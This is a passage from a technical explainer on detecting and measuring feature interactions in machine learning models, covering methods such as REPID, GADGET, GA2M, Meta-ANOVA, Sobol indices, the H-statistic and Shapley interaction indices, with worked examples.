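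*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) automates the search for the interacting feature. It splits the rows into groups as a decision tree does, but chooses splits that make the ICE curves within each group, rather than the outcomes, as similar as possible. It then draws one average curve per group.

1. Calculate the ICE curves for the feature of interest and subtract from each curve its own mean, which removes differences in height.
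2. Measure how much the curves in a group differ by adding up their squared distances from the group's average curve, over all rows i and all grid values z: R = Σz Σᵢ [ICEᵢ(z) − average(z)]².
3. Try every split on every other feature, add the R of the two resulting groups, and keep the split with the lowest total.
4. Repeat within each group until further splits achieve too little.
5. Draw the average curve for each final group, or region.

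Herbinger and colleagues proved that R depends only on interactions with the feature of interest. The feature's own main effect has the same shape in every curve, so subtracting the average removes it.

The product example needs only one split. Suppose four rows cover the combinations of x₂ (1 or −1) and an irrelevant yes-or-no feature x₃, and the grid for x₁ is −1, 0 and 1. The average curve is flat. Each ICE curve is 1 away from it at both ends and meets it in the middle, so each ICE curve adds 2 to R.

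| Split | Curves in each group | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two rising and two falling | 8 |
| On x₃ | One rising and one falling | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| On x₂ | Two identical curves | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Splitting on x₂ removes all of the disagreement, while splitting on x₃ removes none of it, which shows that x₂ is the interacting feature. The split gives a rising line for x₂ = 1 and a falling line for x₂ = −1, and each line is exactly right for every row in its region.

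The share of R that a split removes also measures how strong the interaction is. Herbinger and colleagues tested this on a random forest trained on 500 rows. In the formula that generated the data, the slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. REPID split first on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the differences between the curves, and then on x₁ in both halves, which removed another 14%. The exact shares in the formula are 80% and 20%, so the method ranked the two interactions correctly and estimated their sizes fairly closely.

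They also applied REPID to a forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. On average, the predicted chance of survival fell with age up to about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the passengers by sex, class and fare, among other features, and removed 64% of the differences. The average curve did not describe two of the resulting groups well. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance fell steeply from birth until somewhere between 20 and 30, while for women who travelled in the higher classes or paid a high fare, it was high at every age.

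Herbinger and colleagues later extended the method, as GADGET, to several features at once and to ALE and SHAP plots. The user chooses which features to plot and which features the algorithm may split on. The algorithm then minimises the differences between individual effects, summed over all the plotted features. On a neural network trained on a noisy version of the crossing-lines example, with slopes of 3 and −3, one split at −0.003, close to the true boundary of 0, removed 98.6% of the differences between the curves.

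SHAP values need to be recalculated after each split. Within the region x₂ = 1, the product x₁x₂ is just x₁, so the interaction becomes a main effect and the slope doubles from 0.5 to 1. Herbinger and colleagues tested what happens without recalculation, using data in which up to four features jointly determined the slope of x₁. With partial dependence, ALE or recalculated SHAP values, the algorithm made a second level of splits in about 90% of 30 repetitions. With the original SHAP values, it did so in only 10%, because the interactions among three or four features received too little weight.

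Splits can also be spurious. In one simulation, x₁ interacted with x₂, and x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂ that interacted with nothing. GADGET split on x₃ as well. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the outcomes, retrained the model 100 times, and recorded how much the curves differed when there was nothing to learn. They then excluded features whose curves differed no more than that, which removed x₃ every time.

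The same check, applied to a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals, left only two interacting features, the hour and whether it was a working day. A single split on the working day removed 88% of the disagreement for the two features. The curve for working days had prominent peaks at rush hour and a dip in between, while the curve for other days had roughly the opposite shape, a difference that a single curve for the hour would have obscured.

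Regional curves can also show unequal treatment that an average hides. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on 3,373 defendants to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, would rate them at high risk of violent reoffending. Averaged over all defendants, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET split the defendants at about age 32 and then by number of earlier crimes. The differences by ethnicity and gender were largest among older defendants with many earlier crimes and younger defendants with few. These results describe the researchers' model, which imitates COMPAS's ratings, not COMPAS itself.

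The main drawback is that someone must decide when to stop splitting. A shallow tree leaves some disagreement within its regions, and a deep one produces too many curves to read easily. Herbinger and colleagues suggest limiting the depth and the number of rows per region, and requiring each split to remove at least a set fraction, such as 15%, of the disagreement that the previous split removed.

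### Models that consist of curves

All of these curves describe models that somebody trained without regard to explanation. Another approach is to restrict the model so that the curves are the model. A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

g(prediction) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where b is a constant, each f is a curve learned from the data, and g is a fixed rescaling, such as the logarithm for rates or the log-odds for probabilities. On the scale of g, nothing can bend a curve except its own feature, so the ICE curves are parallel, and partial dependence and ALE have the same shape as the model's own terms. Plotting these terms discards nothing.

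A GAM can't represent an interaction, however. The best it can do for the product x₁x₂ is to predict 0 for every row. GA2M, a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, adds functions of two features:

g(prediction) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

A heat map can show each pairwise term, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. The product needs one heat map and no curves. Explainable Boosting Machines, a popular version in Microsoft's open-source InterpretML library, build each term from many small decision trees and select the pairs automatically.

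Even with an exact formula, the curves are unique only under a further convention. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, point out that one can move part of a model's main effects into a pairwise term without changing any prediction. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals x₁/2 + x₂/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the last part looks like an interaction although the function is additive. The usual rule is that a pairwise term must average to zero over each of its two features, so any nonzero average is moved into the curves.

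*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) examines how much accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to pairs of features. The task is to predict how often a French motor insurance policyholder makes a claim. The paper's model, PIN, is a neural network with this restriction. It turns each of nine features into a list of ten numbers. A small network, shared by all pairs, takes the lists for two features, together with ten learned numbers specific to that pair, and returns a value between 0 and 1. PIN multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results, and takes the exponential of the sum. The sum has 45 terms, 36 for pairs and 9 for single features.

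Richman and colleagues trained the models on 610,206 policies and tested them on 67,801 others. The figures are Poisson deviances, a standard error measure for counts, in hundredths. Those for the networks are averages over repeated training runs.

| Model | Interactions it can represent | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | None | 25.445 |
| GAM | None | 23.956 |
| Ordinary neural network | Any | 23.819 |
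| Credibility Transformer | Any | 23.788 |
| PIN | Pairs only | 23.740 |

The GAM achieves 87% of PIN's improvement over predicting the same rate for everyone. Pairwise terms supply the rest, and the unrestricted networks do no better than PIN. PIN's lead over the transformer, a type of network also used in language models, is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is safer to say PIN matches the transformer. The comparison leaves out boosted trees, which are often used for tabular data.

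Averaging the predictions of ten PINs lowers the error further, to 23.667, compared with 23.711 for an average of Credibility Transformers. But an average of ten exponentials is no longer a sum of pairwise terms on the log scale, so the model with the lowest error is slightly less transparent than a single PIN.

Thirty-six heat maps are also a lot to read. To find the most useful ones, Richman and colleagues kept the fitted GAM fixed, added each pair to it separately, and measured how much the test error fell. The most useful pair was vehicle brand and the driver's bonus-malus level, a rating that rises after claims. Once the model included this pair, the most useful one to add next was the driver's age and bonus-malus level.

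### When pairs are not enough

For some functions, pairwise models and regional curves both fail. Suppose that f = x₁x₂x₃ and that each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every main effect and pairwise interaction is zero, so the best GA2M predicts 0 for every row. The ICE curves for x₁ still slope up or down in every row, but splitting on either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves on each side. Splitting on both would separate them, but an algorithm that stops when no single split helps won't make the first split.

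Including larger interactions soon becomes unmanageable. With 61 features, there are 1,891 possible terms for single features and pairs, and 559,736 for groups of up to four. Choi and colleagues designed Meta-ANOVA to discard most of these before fitting anything, by running an already trained model on changed inputs. To test feature j, the method estimates the slope of the output by moving xⱼ slightly up and down, and then measures how much this slope varies as the other features change:

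I(j) = average over xⱼ of the variance, over the other features, of the slope in xⱼ

I(j) is the spread in Goldstein and colleagues' derivative plot, squared and averaged along the horizontal axis. Choi and colleagues proved that I(j) is zero exactly when feature j has no interactions, so a single test can rule out every group that contains j. The test for a pair uses the difference of differences instead of the slope, and zero rules out every larger group that contains the pair.

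For the product x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is x₂, which has a variance of 1, so x₁ must interact with another feature. The difference of differences for the pair is always 1, so its variance is 0 and no three-way interaction contains both features. After this screening, the method fits a small neural network for each remaining term so that the sum of the terms reproduces the original model's outputs. The resulting surrogate consists of curves, heat maps and, where necessary, larger terms.

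For a set of German credit applications with 61 features, screening reduced the 559,736 candidate terms to 115, and the whole procedure took about 12 minutes. Without screening, fitting only the single features and pairs took 39 minutes, and the available hardware could not handle larger interactions.

Choi and colleagues compared the surrogates with the most accurate unrestricted model they had for each of five datasets. The first two rows below give squared errors, where lower is better. The other three give the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so higher is better.

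| Dataset | Unrestricted model | Pairs only | Up to three features | Up to four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.165 |
| Age of abalone (error) | 0.432 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| German credit (AUROC) | 0.787 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| Online news (AUROC) | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 |
| Letter recognition (AUROC) | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

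On four of the five datasets, limiting interactions to pairs of features raises the error very little. On California house prices, it raises the error by 37%, and allowing interactions among three features still leaves the error 22% higher. Location is probably part of the reason. It is described by two features, latitude and longitude, so an interaction between location and any other feature involves at least three. Similarly, even with pairwise terms, a surrogate for Tan and colleagues' bike-rental network remained clearly less accurate than the network.

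Adding groups of four features closes the gap for house prices, but makes the explanation barely readable. The dataset has only eight features, and the screening kept all 28 pairs, all 56 groups of three, and 20 groups of four, the maximum that Choi and colleagues allowed. With the eight curves for single features, that makes 112 terms. A curve can show a function of one feature and a heat map can show a function of two, but a function of three takes a series of heat maps, and a function of four takes a grid of them.

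The table also measures accuracy in predicting the real outcomes, which differs from faithfulness to the original model. For house prices, Choi and colleagues used SHAP to measure each feature's importance in the boosted trees and compared it with the feature's importance in the surrogate. Latitude, longitude and income were the three most important features in both models. Average household size came fourth in the boosted trees, with 38% of the top feature's importance, but had almost no importance in the surrogate. The two importance measures differ, but that can't explain so large a gap. In one district, household size had the largest SHAP value of all, 0.805, while the surrogate's terms for it totaled 0.004.

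A possible cause is that the researchers rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. A few extreme values squeeze ordinary household sizes into a tiny interval, between 0.001 and 0.004 in their three example districts. Decision trees can still split within such an interval, but a smooth curve hardly changes across it. The surrogate's curves describe its own predictions exactly, but if the boosted trees continue to make the predictions, the curves can be wrong about a feature that the trees rely on, even when both models have nearly the same error.

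## How are interactions found and measured by changing inputs together?

To measure an interaction, we have to change at least two features in the same run. If we only add a job and a guarantor separately to a loan applicant with neither, an additive model could return the same outputs as the actual model, so those runs couldn't reveal the 20-point interaction.

### What one-at-a-time changes miss

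Engineers and scientists face this problem in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output. Their models often simulate rivers, buildings or reactors. A common test starts from a typical case and moves each input in turn to its lowest and highest value. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against this practice.

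Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a cube with one dimension per feature. If we start at the centre and change only one feature in each run, we never get more than half a unit away, so every point we reach lies in the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two features, this ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square. With three features it fills 52% of the cube, and with ten only 0.25%. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, add that the runs explore only a cross of straight lines through the ball's centre.

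For an additive model, the cross is enough, because the effects along each line determine the output everywhere else. When features interact, the other 99.75% of the cube matters too, because its corners are where several features are far from their typical values at once. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which moving one input at a time can miss. It says about 96% of sensitivity analyses had this flaw in 2014. Saltelli and colleagues suggest some reasons why people still move one input at a time. Any change in the output must come from that input, and a simulation is more likely to crash when several inputs move together.

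Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, kept the one-at-a-time change but repeated it from random starting points. At each point, feature j moves by a step Δ, which gives an "elementary effect":

Eⱼ = [f(x with xⱼ raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

With r starting points and d features, this takes r(d + 1) runs. Even two starting points can reveal an interaction. In the loan model, the job's effect is 10 points at one starting point and 30 at the other.

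*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) summarises each feature's elementary effects with two numbers. The mean of their absolute values, μ*, measures how much the feature matters, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how much its effect varies. A feature with a small μ* is negligible. A feature with a large μ* and a small σ has a roughly linear effect without interactions. A large σ means the effect is non-linear, depends on other features, or both.

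Iooss and Lemaître tried this on a simple model of a river and a dyke, with eight inputs and five starting points, or 45 runs in total. Five inputs affected how far the river rose above the dyke, and each had a nearly constant effect. The formula for the river's height multiplies and divides several inputs, so it contains interactions, but they are small over realistic ranges. A linear formula explained 98% of the variance in a separate sample of 100 runs. The cost of flooding and maintenance jumps when the river overflows. For this output, σ was about as large as μ* for the most influential inputs, and a linear formula explained only 70% of the variance.

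Morris's method cannot separate non-linearity from interaction. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) reports that Morris acknowledged this limitation. For example, if f = x₁² and x₁ moves from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, the two elementary effects are −1 and 1, so μ* and σ are both 1. If f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is −1 or 1 equally often, the elementary effects of x₁ are again −1 and 1, so μ* and σ are the same, although only the second function has an interaction.

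### Four runs for a pair, eight for a trio

The four-run contrast from the loan model removes this ambiguity, because it is zero for any function of a single feature, however curved. It also extends to larger sets. For a set T of features, we run the model with every subset L of T present and alternate the signs:

Δ_T v(S) = Σ over all L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × v(S ∪ L)

Here v is the model's output with only the listed features present, as in the Shapley formula, and S is the context, meaning the features outside T that are present throughout. Mathematicians call this a discrete derivative. For one feature it is a simple difference, and for two it is the four-run contrast. For three it takes eight runs:

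f(1,1,1) − f(1,1,0) − f(1,0,1) − f(0,1,1) + f(1,0,0) + f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,1) − f(0,0,0)

Measuring an interaction among n features takes 2ⁿ runs, so ten features take 1,024. Measuring only pairs takes fewer, because pairs can share the reference run and the runs that change one feature alone. With a single reference, 56 runs cover all 45 pairs of ten features, and 5,051 cover all 4,950 pairs of a hundred.

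A contrast measured in one context may not be representative. For example, a three-way AND returns 1 only if all three inputs are 1, so the contrast for x₁ and x₂ is 0 if x₃ is 0, and 1 if x₃ is 1. We therefore have to repeat the contrast in different contexts and decide how to combine the results.

Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, use each row of the data as a context. For each row, they add the changes in output from altering the two features separately and compare the total with the change from altering both. They then test statistically whether the median difference is zero. They measure the output before it is finally rescaled into a probability, because that rescaling can create interactions by itself.

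Testing the median can miss an interaction whose sign varies from row to row. For the product x₁x₂, if each feature is 1 or −1 and is replaced with zero, the difference is positive in half the rows and negative in the other half, so the test finds no interaction. Lee and colleagues checked their method on simulated data with 500 features and 50 interactions, but every feature was 0 or 1 and every coefficient was positive, so this problem could not arise.

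### Shares of the variance

Squaring the effects before averaging them prevents such cancellation. The Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do this with the functional decomposition. If the features are independent, the variances of its terms add up to the variance of the output. Iooss and Lemaître define three kinds of index:

- The first-order index Sⱼ is the share of the variance that comes from feature j's own term.
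- The pairwise index Sⱼₖ is the share that comes from the interaction between j and k.
- The total index is Sⱼ plus the shares of all interactions that involve j, of any size.

Friedman's H-statistic measures interactions with partial dependence, the average of the ICE curves. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compare the joint partial dependence on two features with the sum of the two separate ones. If each function has an average of zero over the data, then

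H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

where the functions take the feature values of row i. H² is 0 if the features don't interact, and 1 if their joint effect consists entirely of interaction.

The table gives these measures for the product x₁x₂, with two ranges of inputs, and for the loan model. Each feature takes its two values equally often, independently of the other feature.

| | x₁x₂, inputs −1 or 1 | x₁x₂, inputs 0 or 2 | Loan model |
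|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 1 | 3 | 181.25 |
| First-order indices | 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.55 and 0.31 |
| Pairwise index | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Total indices | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.69 and 0.45 |
| H² | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The first two columns describe the same formula. When the inputs average 0, all of the variance comes from the interaction, but when they average 1, two thirds comes from main effects. So the strength of an interaction depends on the distribution of the inputs, as well as on the choice of reference. The total indices can sum to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every feature in it.

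There are 2^d − 1 Sobol indices for d features, so analysts usually compute only the first-order and total ones. A feature's total index minus its first-order index is the share of variance from interactions that involve it, but this doesn't show which other features are involved. We can estimate the total index by changing one feature at a time. For feature j, we redraw its value in each row, square the change in output, average over the rows and divide by twice the output's variance. For the product of −1s and 1s, half of the redraws change the output by 2, so the average squared change is 2 and the index is 1. If a model predicts perfectly, the average squared change equals permutation importance, which was also 2 for each feature of the product.

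Estimating the first-order and total indices of all d features from N rows takes N(d + 2) runs. Iooss and Lemaître note that estimating a single index to within 10% can require 10,000 runs. In *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012), a variance-based analysis of a model with 12 inputs takes at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris's method and ten times as many as a version of that method that also moves features in pairs.

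Unlike the Sobol indices, the H-statistic divides by the joint effect of the two features instead of the variance of the whole output, so it can be large for an interaction that hardly affects the output. For f = 10x₃ + 0.1x₁x₂, with inputs of −1 or 1, the interaction accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, but H² for x₁ and x₂ is 1. This probably explains a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), which fitted boosted trees to simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ interacted. The H-statistic missed this pair and ranked x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀ highest, although none of these four features appeared in the formula that generated the data. A fitted model depends slightly on irrelevant features by accident, and dividing one tiny effect by another can give a large ratio.

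One safeguard is to compare H² with the values it takes when there are no interactions. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes software that does this by refitting the model to artificial datasets without interactions and recomputing H² for each. This multiplies an already large number of model runs. Each partial dependence function takes a run for every combination of two rows, so a single pair of inputs in a dataset of 1,000 rows needs about three million runs. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) warns that using a sample of the rows makes H² unstable.

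### Interaction scores for a single prediction

Sobol indices and the H-statistic describe a whole dataset, and neither has a sign. Several methods explain one prediction by extending the Shapley value from single features to sets of features. For a pair, most of these methods take a weighted average of the four-run contrast over all possible contexts, and they differ in the weights.

The oldest is the Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens. For a set T, it gives a context S the weight

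(d − |T| − |S|)! |S|! / (d − |T| + 1)!

If T is a single feature, this is the ordinary Shapley weight. In the three-way AND, each pair has two contexts, each weighted ½. At (1, 1, 1), with a reference of 0, the contrast is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it, so each pair scores 0.5. The three pair scores sum to 1.5, and adding the three Shapley values of ⅓ gives 2.5, although the output is 1. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that this index's scores no longer sum to the output once it includes interactions.

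SHAP interaction values restore the sum by taking each pair's score out of the single-feature scores, half from each feature:

main effect of i = φᵢ − ½ × (sum of the Shapley interaction indices of all pairs that contain i)

For the loan model, the interaction is 20, so the main effects are 20 − 10 = 10 for the job and 15 − 10 = 5 for the guarantor. Together with the starting 50, these three scores reproduce all four outputs. Software usually shows the scores in a symmetric table, where each pair has two cells that each hold half its score. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the correction to sets of any size. Their n-Shapley values include interactions of up to n features. Setting n = 1 gives the Shapley values, n = 2 gives SHAP interaction values, and n = d gives the full functional decomposition.

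The Shapley–Taylor index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2019), scores the largest permitted sets of features differently from smaller ones. If the largest sets are pairs, a single feature's score is how much it changes the output when added alone to the reference, and the pairs share the rest of the change. In the three-way AND, a pair's interaction gets a weight of ⅔ when measured without the third feature and ⅓ when measured with it. The interaction is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it, so each pair scores ⅓. As Sarpong and Commey note, the index becomes the ordinary Shapley value if it allows only single features.

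Tsai and colleagues introduced Faith-Shap, which fits a surrogate to predict the model's output for every subset of features. The surrogate has one term per feature and one per pair, and Faith-Shap reports their coefficients. The fit uses Shapley's weights and must be exact for the full set and the empty set. The method extends Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression from single features to pairs.

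These methods agree about the loan model, but not about ANDs of three or four inputs.

| Method, with pairs as the largest sets | Three-way AND: each pair, each feature | Four-way AND: each pair, each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.25 |
| SHAP interaction values (n = 2) | 0.5, −0.17 | 0.33, −0.25 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.33, 0 | 0.17, 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5, −0.17 | 0.3, −0.2 |

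Neither function has any pairwise interaction. The three-way AND consists of a single three-way term, which each method spreads differently over smaller sets. If we allow sets of three, all methods but the first give the set of three a score of 1 and every other set a score of 0.

The choice of method depends on what the scores are for. The three-way AND outputs 0 with one or two features present and 1 with all three. For one, two and three features, Faith-Shap's surrogate predicts −⅙, ⅙ and 1, while the Shapley–Taylor scores predict 0, ⅓ and 1. Over the six subsets with one or two features, the squared errors sum to ⅙ for Faith-Shap and ⅓ for Shapley–Taylor, so Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output after removing features. But its score of −⅙ for a single feature seems to mean that the feature lowers the output, which no feature does in any context. The Shapley–Taylor score of 0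 correctly gives the effect of adding one feature to the reference.

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that such disagreements disappear if a model is a sum of terms with at most n features each. In that case, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, all computed up to sets of n features, give identical scores, and each score equals the model's own term for that set. This holds when the replacement values for missing features do not depend on the features that remain, or when all features are independent. Ordinary SHAP values are therefore exact for a GAM, and SHAP interaction values are exact for a GA2M. It also follows that if two of these methods give different scores for pairs, the model must contain interactions among three or more features.

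The number of features that interact at once varies greatly between models. Bordt and von Luxburg computed the full decomposition of several classifiers on four small datasets and measured the average number of features per interaction, weighted by the size of each interaction's effect. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar known cases, had a very high average, yet it tended to be less accurate than a GAM with no interactions. Its predictions are also easy to explain by showing the similar cases. A long list of interactions can therefore mean that features are the wrong units for the explanation.

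Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate, even when a computer can run the model on every subset. When the replacement values come from a sample of the data, each output in the contrast is an average with some random error. For seven features, the contrast combines 128 such averages, and if their errors are independent, the total error is about 11 times the error of a single average. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with functions that alternate between 0 and 1 like the squares of a chessboard, so that their only term is an interaction among all the relevant features. With up to a million samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. Small samples also produced false interactions among fewer features.

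After the model has run on every subset, software still has to turn the outputs into scores. Kim and Lee made this step up to 280 times faster for Faith-Shap. With 20 features, which have about a million subsets, this step takes less than ten seconds. Language models with hundreds of inputs require different estimators.

### Splitting an interaction unequally

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides an interaction according to how it develops as the features move from their starting values to their final ones, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. The method breaks each feature's move into m small steps, treats every step as a separate player in Shapley's game, and adds up the credit for each feature's steps.

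Suppose f = x₁²x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, but it stays at 0 if only one feature moves, so the whole change is an interaction. With one step per feature, each feature gets 0.5. With two steps per feature, x₁ gets 0.583 and x₂ gets 0.417. As the steps become smaller, the shares approach ⅔ and ⅓, the Integrated Gradients scores.

In Belahcen and Mussard's test on German credit applications, the new split changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. In a model of heart disease, equal splitting gave cholesterol a positive score, while their method gave it a negative one. They call the positive score an error, but this depends on accepting the path through intermediate values as the right standard, which is the same choice that separates Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value. The path also adds nothing for the loan model. A person either has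 a guarantor or doesn't, so the method uses a mixture of the outputs at both ends in place of intermediate values, and with two yes-or-no features this gives an equal split.

### How a feature acts in its context

All of these scores measure the size of an interaction, but opposite kinds of logic can produce interactions of the same size and sign. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example with an OR function and an AND function, where both inputs are binary and a missing input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both inputs are 1 for the OR function, while x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 for the AND function.

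| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs known | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | 0 |
| Neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the OR, x₁ is unnecessary because x₂ already guarantees an output of 1, while in the AND, x₁ has no effect because x₂ rules out an output of 1. The interaction and the Shapley value of x₁ are the same in both cases. The effect of x₂ alone differs, raising the average output by 0.25 in the OR and lowering it by 0.25 in the AND.

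Oh's method uses this third quantity. For each feature of the case being explained, it draws rows from the training data as references, usually 100 or 200 of them, and runs the model in four states: the case itself, the case with the feature's value taken from the reference row, the reference row with the feature's value taken from the case, and the reference row itself. Three differences follow:

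- The standalone effect is the change from putting the feature's value into the reference row.
- The in-context effect is the change from restoring the feature's value to the rest of the case.
- The effect of the remaining features is the change from the reference row to the case without the feature's own value.

Subtracting the standalone effect from the in-context effect gives the four-run contrast between the feature and all the other features as a group. Oh averages each quantity over the reference rows and assigns the first label in this table whose condition holds.

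| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inactive | The standalone and in-context effects are both negligible |
| Standalone | The two effects are about equal |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs |
| Amplified | The effect is larger in context |
| Redundant | The effect is smaller in context, and the remaining features alone supply at least half of the difference |
| Gated | The effect is smaller in context, and the remaining features do not make up for it |

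In the example, x₁ has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0 in both functions, although it is redundant in the OR and gated in the AND.

By default, Oh treats an effect as negligible if it is below 10% of the standard deviation of the model's output. On models fitted to simulated data, the labels matched those from the true formula in 95% of cases with this threshold, but in only 60–70% with a threshold of 1%. Tree models in particular have small random steps that look like interactions unless they are filtered out. Oh also repeats the labelling on 300 random resamples of the reference rows and reports how often the most common label occurs.

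To find which features interact, Oh computes the four-run contrast for pairs of features, keeping all other features at their actual values. The test used eight features and seven formulas with known interactions, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄. For each case, Oh took as many top-ranked pairs as the formula had interacting pairs and counted how many were real. The share was 0.998 with the true formulas as the models. With a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network trained on 3,000 noisy rows, it was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for dedicated interaction indices such as n-Shapley values. The H-statistic, which ranks pairs only for the whole dataset, scored 1 for the forest, 0.54 for the boosted trees and 0.15 for the neural network.

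The method's advantage is therefore in describing interactions rather than finding them. In a second test, Oh measured how often each approach correctly identified how a feature was acting. Oh's labels were right in 86–88% of cases. Using only the signs and sizes of the Shapley-based scores for x₁ and for its pair with x₂ gave the right answer in about 50% of cases and never separated redundant from gated features. But similar rules applied to n-Shapley values, with the total score of the other features added, were right in 88–91% of cases, so a full set of Shapley scores already contains the necessary information.

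Labelling every feature takes about three runs per feature for each reference row, which made the method 1.4 to 15 times slower than a standard SHAP approximation. Checking every pair would take far longer, so Oh first ranks the features by how much they interact with all the others together and then tests pairs among the top 12. In simulations with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, all ten interacting features always reached the top 12. With 50 features, ranking first reduced the time per case from 41 seconds to 4 without missing any additional pairs.

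On real data, features with nearly the same SHAP value often affect predictions in different ways. Oh explained 60 predictions of a random forest on each of four datasets, labelled each feature's effect, and kept the 812 labels that were not "inactive" and recurred in at least 80% of the resamples. Among pairs whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, the labels differed in 45% of pairs for medical insurance, 51% for wine quality and for bike rentals, and 57% for California house prices. Some of these pairs involved the same feature in two cases. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but its effect was standalone in one and amplified in the other.

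Oh also estimated that interactions make up 42–79% of the explained effect across six datasets and six kinds of model. This is probably too high, because the calculation takes the absolute values of interactions before averaging over the reference rows, so random variation adds to their total. For standalone effects, it averages first, which lets random variation cancel.

A random forest predicted medical charges in an insurance dataset of 1,338 people, using features such as age, body-mass index (BMI) and smoking. On its own, being a smoker raised the predicted charge by about $18,800. Interaction with the other features added $7,198 on average for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and subtracted $8,804 for smokers with a lower BMI. In total, smoking therefore raised the prediction by roughly $26,000 for the first group and $10,000 for the second. In the pairwise contrast, smoking and BMI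 had the largest average interaction, at $3,464, almost four times that of the next pair, age and number of children.

Simply changing smokers to non-smokers in the model, and vice versa, gave effects that correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects. The first group contained only seven people, so the dollar averages are rough. Oh has not yet tested whether the labels help people understand a model better than scores do.

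## Can a score predict how the output will respond to a change?

An applicant who learns that income added 8 points to a loan estimate will probably expect a higher income to add more. This expectation can be wrong. In the earlier example of x², the score at x = 0.5 is negative even though raising x raises the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if a model is flexible enough, no way of reading SHAP values or Integrated Gradients scores is guaranteed to predict the effect of a small change better than random guessing.

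### Choosing between two descriptions of the model

The theorems apply to scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a prediction always add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline, such as the average output over the data. It is linear if, when models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the separate models. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this means that in a model that adds up one curve per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. People often cite both properties as reasons to trust these methods.

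Suppose a user has to choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near one input, such as whether the estimate rises or falls if the applicant's income goes up slightly. The user applies a rule to the scores, such as answering "rises" whenever the score for income is positive. The rule's sensitivity is how reliably it gives "rises" when the output rises, and its specificity is how reliably it gives "falls" when the output falls. Both figures are for the least favourable model in the class under consideration.

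Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every rule based on the scores obeys the same limit:

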